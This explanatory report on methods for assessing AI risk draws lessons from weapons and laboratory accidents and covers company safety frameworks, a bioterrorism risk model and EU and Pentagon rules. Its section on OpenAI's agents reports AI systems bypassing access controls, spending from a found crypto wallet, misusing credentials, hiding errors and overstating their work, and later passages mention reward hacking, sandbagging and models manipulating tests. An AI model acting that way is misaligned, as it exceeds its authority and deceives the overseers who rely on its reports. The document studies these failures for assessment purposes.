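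In another correction in the August report, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk that its models would help someone make known chemical or biological weapons, though only to "low". It had discovered that one of the filters meant to block dangerous requests had had a gap for eleven months, as a security blogger explains in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The earlier rating was therefore based partly on a safeguard that was not fully working, much as workers in the laboratory accidents wrongly believed that a microbe was dead.

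### OpenAI's misbehaving agents

Brundage and colleagues deliberately left out unintended harm, which made up much of the trouble with AI in 2026. By mid-October, OpenAI had published 19 cases in which its agents, AI models that carry out tasks by themselves, did things their developers had not authorised and would not have wanted. Most happened in May or June, and OpenAI often discovered them months later, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*.

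In one case, a government website blocked an agent's request for data, so the agent got around the access controls and downloaded 24 years of figures on hospital beds, although it repeatedly questioned in its written reasoning whether this was ethical. In another, a model found the details of a cryptocurrency wallet online and made a payment from it to finish a test, reasoning that the money was "effectively abandoned". Kanchwala reported in *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework* that six cases published in September included hiding errors, misusing passwords and other credentials, and moving files online.

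OpenAI had described similar behaviour in its system cards, the safety reports it issues with new models. The card for o1-preview, from September 2024, describes a hacking exercise in which the target computer had failed to start. The model found a badly configured control program, used it to start a new copy of the target, and made the copy print the answer. OpenAI considered this harmless but noted that the model had gathered more resources when its task proved impossible. The GPT-5 card, from August 2025, covers the hiding of errors. It reports signs of deception, such as claiming to have done work the model had not done, in 2.1 percent of the answers GPT-5 gave after reasoning, down from 4.8 percent for o3.

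So OpenAI had seen both kinds of failure in its own tests, but its system cards did not estimate how often an agent would break into someone else's system. The cards also mainly assessed models that were ready for customers, while the six September cases involved unreleased models in training or testing. A system card comes out with the model, too late to warn anyone about its behavior during training. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), an outside evaluation, did examine the right setting. Shortly before most of the incidents, it assessed the risk from agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

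Training may be one cause. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio argued in September that the programs that grade a model's work sometimes fail to detect cheating and reward it, which makes the model more likely to cheat again. In the hospital case, an automated grader marked some improper answers as correct. OpenAI has since cut its models off from the live internet during training and testing, improved the grading and extended its monitoring.

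The 19 cases can't be used to calculate a failure rate, because OpenAI has not said how many tasks its agents completed without incident. They also don't show that OpenAI's models behave worse than those of a company that publishes nothing. The cluster in May and June may reflect problems with one group of models, or only a thorough search of the records for those months. Wider monitoring will probably uncover more cases even if the agents improve.

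### Scores so far, and forecasts still open

The table leaves out the 2022 tournament and Anthropic's estimate of its research speed, because their checkable results on AI concern capability, not harm.

| Question | 2018 report | GPT-2, 2019 | Biological forecasts, 2025 | Mythos Preview, 2026 | OpenAI system cards, 2024–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of harm | Partly right: fraud and hacking, but not fake pornography | Partly right: propaganda, with little effect | Not checkable yet | Not checkable: access was restricted | Right: agents evaded controls and hid errors |
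| Cause | Right: AI replaced skilled work | Partly right: later models, not GPT-2 | Not checkable yet | Not checkable | Partly right: persistence, but perhaps also faulty grading |
| Size or probability | Not addressed | Not addressed | Not checkable yet | Not addressed | Not addressed for break-ins |
| Timing | Partly right: fakes roughly on time, hacking late | Wrong: about five years early | Wrong for the capability, not checkable yet for the harm | Not addressed | Not addressed |
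| Conditions of use | Partly right: criminals and states, but no terrorist swarms | Wrong: GPT-2 was too weak | Not checkable yet | Not checkable | Wrong: unreleased models in training |
| Did anyone act on it? | Partly right: OpenAI tried a staged release | Right: OpenAI delayed the full model | Not checkable | Right: selected organisations repaired flaws | Partly right: stronger controls, but after the incidents |

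More of the tournament's questions can be checked in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters put the probability at 1 percent and the experts at 9 percent. Naming a judge avoids a dispute over the definition, but it makes the answer depend on one person's opinion.

The organisers will also score forecasts of laboratory escapes when, as with COVID-19, nobody can establish where a disease came from. A panel will estimate the probability that each outbreak began in a laboratory, and a 30 percent chance will count as 0.3 of an escape.

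## Choosing methods for an AI risk assessment

People who assess an AI system in 2026 face much the same choices as earlier assessors. They must decide what use to assume, how to test the system, whether to put a number on the harm, what finding should trigger action, who should check the work and what to record afterwards. Koessler and Schuett advise AI companies to combine several methods and to assess a model before both training and release. In a survey they cite, 98 percent of 51 experts wanted an assessment before release and 94 percent wanted one before training. An assessment at release would have come too late for the OpenAI agents that misbehaved during training or testing.

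### Describing the conditions of use

The US Army planned to use its rockets in a particular war, though it was wrong about which one. A general-purpose AI model, by contrast, has no single intended use. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) treats this as a basic obstacle to assessing military AI, because engineers can judge safety only for a stated task and setting.

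An assessor can fill the gap by working forwards from a user to the harm, as in a scenario, or backwards from a harm by repeatedly asking how it might occur. A bow tie diagram combines the two by putting the causes of an accident on one side, its consequences on the other and the safeguards in between, so a reader can see what depends on each safeguard. A standard list of risks helps catch whole categories that a group might overlook, such as fake pornography, which the 2018 report on malicious use left out.

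The leading AI companies describe a few catastrophic uses in some detail. For example, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) distinguishes people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, from a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top universities. This is much more useful than just saying "terrorists", but it omits how long either group would keep trying, which matters in the calculation below. The Patriot's designers would have benefited from a similar description that also stated what would happen if each assumption proved wrong.

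### Testing what the system can do

The cheapest test is a set of questions with known answers. Experts can also red-team a model by trying to get dangerous help from it. The most realistic test is a randomised trial, in which some people attempt a task with AI and others without it. But a trial takes weeks or months, and a stronger model may be released before it ends. The choice of method can change the conclusion. In 2025, AI matched expert virologists on a written test but gave novices no detectable help in a laboratory trial.

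It is easier to show that a model can do something than that it can't. Anthropic (2026) said in February that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had reached its threshold for AI research, and that doing so took more subjective judgement than it would like. In August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. Buyers of the M85 submunition had a similar problem because they needed hundreds of firings without a dud to show that the dud rate was low. Treating "we cannot rule it out" as a positive result will cause some false alarms, but it prevents a weak test from being used as reassurance.

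Anthropic's policy warns that AI models may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate tests. Ammunition testers never had this problem, because a submunition behaves the same way whether or not anyone is testing it. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* lists "sandbagging", meaning deliberate underperformance, among the dangers for which OpenAI is still developing tests.

### Estimating the chance of harm

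Some assessors stop at the capability test and describe a hazard without giving a probability. Others ask experts for a single figure, and in the 2015 study of biological attacks the answers ranged from 1 to 100 percent. Others estimate each step towards the harm separately, as Righetti (2025) does in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* for GovAI, a non-profit research organisation.

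Righetti considers the risk that one person or a very small group makes a virus and starts an epidemic that kills at least 10,000 people. He compares the present risk with the risk if AI passes two tests. In the first, a trial finds that AI enables an extra 10 percent of science and engineering graduates to make an influenza virus within three months. In the second, graduates with AI write attack plans that judges give an average score of 7 out of 9. Teams with only the internet scored 3.5 in a 2023 study.

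The model multiplies six inputs. Arrows show what changes if AI passes both tests:

| Input | Biology PhDs | Science and engineering graduates | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with enough money | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Share able to make a known virus in a laboratory | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Share of those who would also succeed outside a laboratory trial | 67% | 26–33% | 26–33% |
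| People per million who would try in a given year | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Chance that a released virus causes an epidemic | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Deaths in such an epidemic | 2.5 million | 2.5 million | 2.5 million |

Righetti labels the third row of his tables as the share who would be caught or stopped, but uses it as a success rate in his calculation. He gives both 26 and 33 percent for the two larger groups.

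He gave most inputs a range and ran the calculation 100,000 times with values drawn at random. Six specialists and five superforecasters then entered their own estimates. The brackets run from the 5th to the 95th percentile:

| Result | Now | If AI passes both tests |
|---|---|---|
| People able to carry out the technical work | 89,000 (23,000 to 405,000) | 981,000 (206,000 to 4.9 million) |
| Yearly chance of an epidemic | 0.15% (0.02 to 1.4) | 1.05% (0.15 to 12.75) |
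| Expected deaths a year | 2,000 (146 to 35,000) | 14,000 (1,200 to 305,000) |
| Reviewers' yearly chance | 0.1% (0.01 to 1) | 0.6% (0.1 to 3.3) |
| Reviewers' expected deaths a year | 2,000 (100 to 68,000) | 8,000 (550 to 250,000) |

The number of capable people rises elevenfold but the risk only sevenfold, because most of the newly capable people are graduates, who Righetti thinks are less likely than biology PhDs to try. In a worse scenario, where AI also helps discover new viruses, the figure rises to 52,000 deaths a year.

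Righetti's figure of 2,000 "expected" deaths a year is the median of his simulated results, which is why it is lower than the 3,750 obtained by multiplying a 0.15 percent chance by 2.5 million deaths. A few very high values pull the average well above the median. If the results are roughly lognormal, like most of his inputs, his ranges imply averages about four times the medians, or some 8,000 deaths a year now and nearly 60,000 with AI. A government doing a cost-benefit analysis should use the averages.

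Most of the uncertainty comes from two inputs, how many biology PhDs would try and how deadly the worst epidemics would be. For each, the top of the range is a hundred times the bottom. The range for deadliness is at least based on four centuries of records of natural epidemics. For the number who would try, Righetti compared several kinds of rare violence and chose a rate similar to that of publicly known attempts to assassinate American presidents, about 32 per 400 million person-years. He then used his judgement to adjust that rate for each group.

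Police and intelligence files could improve that estimate, because public records miss plots that people abandoned or the police stopped quietly. Only about eight American ricin cases have become public this century, roughly one every three years, but some specialists told Righetti that more than ten people a year intend to use the poison. The absence of attacks is a weaker check. The model implies about a 1 percent chance each year that someone releases such a virus, with a range up to 8 percent. The chance of twenty years without a release would be 82 percent at the middle figure and 19 percent at the top one.

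Laboratory trials can measure how much AI helps. The 2025 trial, which used the models of that time, found no sign of the 10-point gain in Righetti's first test, even though its volunteers had materials and a schedule. Righetti estimates that of the people who work on a weapon for a month, only about a third would continue for three months and 8 percent for a year, so AI would not change the total much unless it helped impatient people.

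The effect of the gain could also depend on how many graduates are willing to make a virus. The model gives fewer than 10,000 deaths a year if the only change is that 10 percent of graduates are able to make one, and fewer than 33,000 if the only change is that one graduate per million is willing to try. With both changes, it gives more than 100,000.

The reviewers' medians are close to Righetti's, but this is weak support because they had read his draft before answering. Individual reviewers differed much more, and in several cases two reviewers' ranges for the same input did not overlap. In the larger survey behind the model, experts split into two groups over whether anyone already knows of a virus design that could start an epidemic. The model's main advantage over the Lugar survey is that readers can find these disagreements and change the disputed inputs.

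### Setting a threshold for action

Companies mostly tie their safeguards to capability thresholds instead of estimates of harm. They commit to stronger safeguards once an AI model reaches, or is expected to reach, a specified level of ability, which they can test for before anyone is hurt.

| Developer | Dangers covered | What crossing a threshold leads to |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Known and novel chemical or biological weapons, sabotage by AI, automated research | Stronger safeguards and public risk reports |
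| OpenAI | Biological and chemical weapons, hacking, AI self-improvement | Safeguards that depend on the danger and the level |
| Google DeepMind | Weapons of mass destruction, hacking, manipulation, automated research, loss of human control | Tighter security and a documented case for safety |

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two levels of capability: "High", which could make existing routes to severe harm worse, and "Critical", which could open new ones. A model rated High in biology must be protected against theft, and safeguards against misuse must be in place before its release. The critical blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out that the 2025 text did not yet specify the response to a Critical rating. This gap became important when OpenAI could not rule out such a rating for Astra.

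Google DeepMind calls its thresholds "critical capability levels" in its Frontier Safety Framework, which it revised in September 2025. Its testers look for early warnings below each level so that a model does not pass a level unnoticed between tests.

In February 2026, Anthropic weakened the link between thresholds and safeguards. It had previously promised to keep the risk from its models acceptable whatever its competitors did. Its new policy separates what the company plans to do from stricter measures that it recommends for the whole industry but will not promise to follow alone. Anthropic argues that if careful developers pause while careless ones continue, the careless ones will set the pace of development. This may be true, but under the new policy, crossing a threshold no longer guarantees the full set of safeguards.

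Much depends on how a threshold is worded. Anthropic's threshold for automated research is met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if the company were to "observe or expect" AI progress at twice the earlier rate, with AI plausibly responsible for much of the increase. Twice the rate means two years' progress in one, so if a normal year brings a ninefold improvement, a doubled year brings an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9).

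When Anthropic declared on November 10 that it had met this threshold, it relied on expected rather than observed progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) notes that the safety report for the company's newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had stated a day earlier that the model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Both statements can be true because the report concerns a single model and the declaration concerns the direction of the company's research.

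Acting on an expectation is a sensible answer to the Collingridge dilemma, since safeguards take time to build. The Army could have acted on the 20-hour limit that the Israeli data implied for the Patriot instead of waiting for a failure. But an expectation is a forecast, and Anthropic declared its expectation without giving a rate, date or probability that could be scored later. Using an expectation as the trigger also gives a company considerable freedom, because the company decides what it expects.

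Khlaaf and Myers West object that companies should not set these limits at all. They cite Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of nuclear risk analysis, who thought that technical experts should measure risks and a democratic society should decide which to accept. Starr proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people. Righetti's 14,000 deaths a year worldwide would be fewer than two per million, yet Righetti concludes that this meets OpenAI's definition of severe harm, which includes the death or grave injury of thousands of people. Neither standard is obviously wrong, so choosing between them is a political decision. An average also doesn't show that most years would bring no deaths and one might bring millions.

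### Legal duties for civilian and military AI

The European Union's AI Act puts legal duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. It presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers must test these models, including by trying to make them misbehave. They must also assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026.

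A code of practice from July 2025 explains how to comply. Developers who sign it must consider at least four dangers: weapons of mass destruction, hacking, harmful manipulation and loss of human control. They set their own criteria for acceptable risk and send a report to the EU's AI Office before putting a model on the market. They must estimate how likely and how severe each harm is, but they may use words rather than numbers. OTA's forecast about missile defence had the same weakness, because readers took its phrase "significant probability" to mean anything from remote to likely. Signing is voluntary, but companies that decline must show in another way that they obey the law.

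The Act does not cover AI intended exclusively for military use, as the Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict* notes, and no global agreement covers it either. The US Defense Department adopted five principles for AI in 2020. One of them, reliability, requires developers to define a system's uses and test it across those uses, but the principles do not set an acceptable failure rate.

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 is more specific about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further action by an operator. The January 2023 version requires designs that let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but a person need not approve every shot. Developers must test the weapon in realistic conditions against an adversary who adapts, and test it again if machine learning changes how it operates. Senior officials must review most such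 weapons before development and again before use.

The directive exempts some weapons from the senior review, including supervised systems that defend bases or ships against sudden attacks. This exemption would cover a Patriot battery guarding a base, even though Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003. The deputy defence secretary can also waive the review when the military need is urgent. Because the directive is a policy, not a law, the Pentagon can rewrite it, but must tell Congress within 30 days. A contract with OpenAI in early 2026 still cited the 2023 version.

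Article 36 of the 1977 protocol also requires countries that have joined it to review whether new AI weapons are lawful. Test results from an earlier version of the software may not apply to the version soldiers receive, so a substantial update should lead to a new review.

### Obtaining outside review

Outside reviewers are most useful when they can see the calculations as well as the conclusions. The National Research Council found the nearly 70 percent chance of an outbreak from the Kansas laboratory by adding up figures that officials had already produced. Anthropic's policy promises reviewers a nearly complete copy of its risk report and asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. They must have no financial interest in the company and must say whether they agree with its redactions. In its review of the August report, METR let Anthropic remove confidential material but kept the right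 to disclose that material had been removed and whether any finding depended on it.

Anthropic must obtain a full review when a heavily redacted report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the threshold for automated research. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust approves the choice of reviewers and can request a public or private review of all or part of any report. The November declaration leaves it unclear whether Anthropic must obtain a full review, because Anthropic says the company has met the threshold but its newest model has not. The policy would be stronger if the declaration itself triggered the review.

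### Recording incidents and revising the assessment

The EU code gives a developer two days to report to the AI Office after learning that its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious security breach and ten for a death. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, gives large developers 15 days to report critical safety incidents, or one day if lives are in immediate danger. These deadlines start when the company learns of the incident, so they do little about late discovery. OpenAI found many cases of misbehavior by its agents months after they happened.

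Public collections such as the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC rely largely on press reports. Like the reports of laboratory accidents, they show how systems fail but not how often.

Researchers have begun to use these collections to forecast the risks of new products by analogy. *RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) matched 2,034 incidents with 10,443 AI products. Its program chooses incidents by a fixed rule, comparing each one with the product on their descriptions and on eight features, such as the technology, the field of use and the intended users. It then shows the five most relevant incidents and uses a language model to describe how something similar might happen with the new product.

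The program's choices beat a simpler method's in 86.2 percent of comparisons. But a language model judged those comparisons, and a second one had supplied the relevance ratings used to train the program. So Tang and colleagues measured whether the chosen incidents seemed relevant, not whether they predicted harm. A better test would give the program only incidents recorded before a certain date and check which products later caused the harms it suggested.

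They also asked 21 people to use the program and added 13 features based on their comments, including existing safeguards, vulnerable groups and the laws that apply. Most of these features describe the conditions of use, which the first version had mostly limited to a product's field, users and setting.

Recording incidents is of little use unless someone compares them with the forecast. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months and promises to discuss models it began using between reports, goals it missed, and changes to its safeguards, but its policy does not require it to score its earlier risk estimates. The Pentagon had the same gap for years with its estimates of civilian casualties. An AI company could fill this gap with little effort by listing a few dated probabilities in each report and scoring them in the next.

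### Does the record of older technologies apply?

The case against applying the historical record to AI begins with how quickly AI changes and how widely it is used. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) argues that AI is unusually hard to govern because it develops quickly, has many applications and has an uncertain future. A company can replace a model within months, while an army may fire the same shell for decades. The dud rate of a submunition or the death toll per ton of bombs therefore can't be used to estimate the failure rate of an AI agent.

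How far the historical record applies also depends on what AI turns out to be. The Federation of American Scientists describes three views: that AI is overhyped, that it is a powerful but normal technology like electricity, and that it may become an autonomous power beyond human control. Past weapons are a reasonable guide under the second view but a much poorer one under the third, because an autonomous AI might try to deceive its testers, which no past weapon could do. People also survived the failures in the historical cases and could study them to improve later assessments, but they would not have that chance if the first serious loss of control over AI were irreversible.

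Khlaaf and Myers West reply that nuclear engineers developed risk analysis for a new and frightening technology during an arms race, and that it can also cover AI's unfamiliar failures. The strongest support for their view is that military and AI assessments share faults that don't depend on the physics of the weapon. The Army assumed the wrong battlefield for its rockets, and OpenAI's safety reports concentrated on released models when agents were misbehaving in training. The Pentagon did not compare its casualty estimates with actual deaths, and OpenAI has not said how many tasks its agents completed without incident. Officials also set aside warnings about the Patriot's automatic mode because the system seemed to work.

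AI's breadth makes the first fault more likely, because assessors have more conditions of use to get wrong, and its speed leaves them less time to correct the second. So the old numbers do not apply to AI, but the checks for these faults do, at least while people can still test, correct and withdraw AI systems. The Federation of American Scientists suggests asking of any AI policy what evidence would change it and whether that evidence will arrive in time. One practical way to apply this to an assessment is to state which new model, group of users or level of access would make its conclusions invalid, and to repeat the work when one of them appears.
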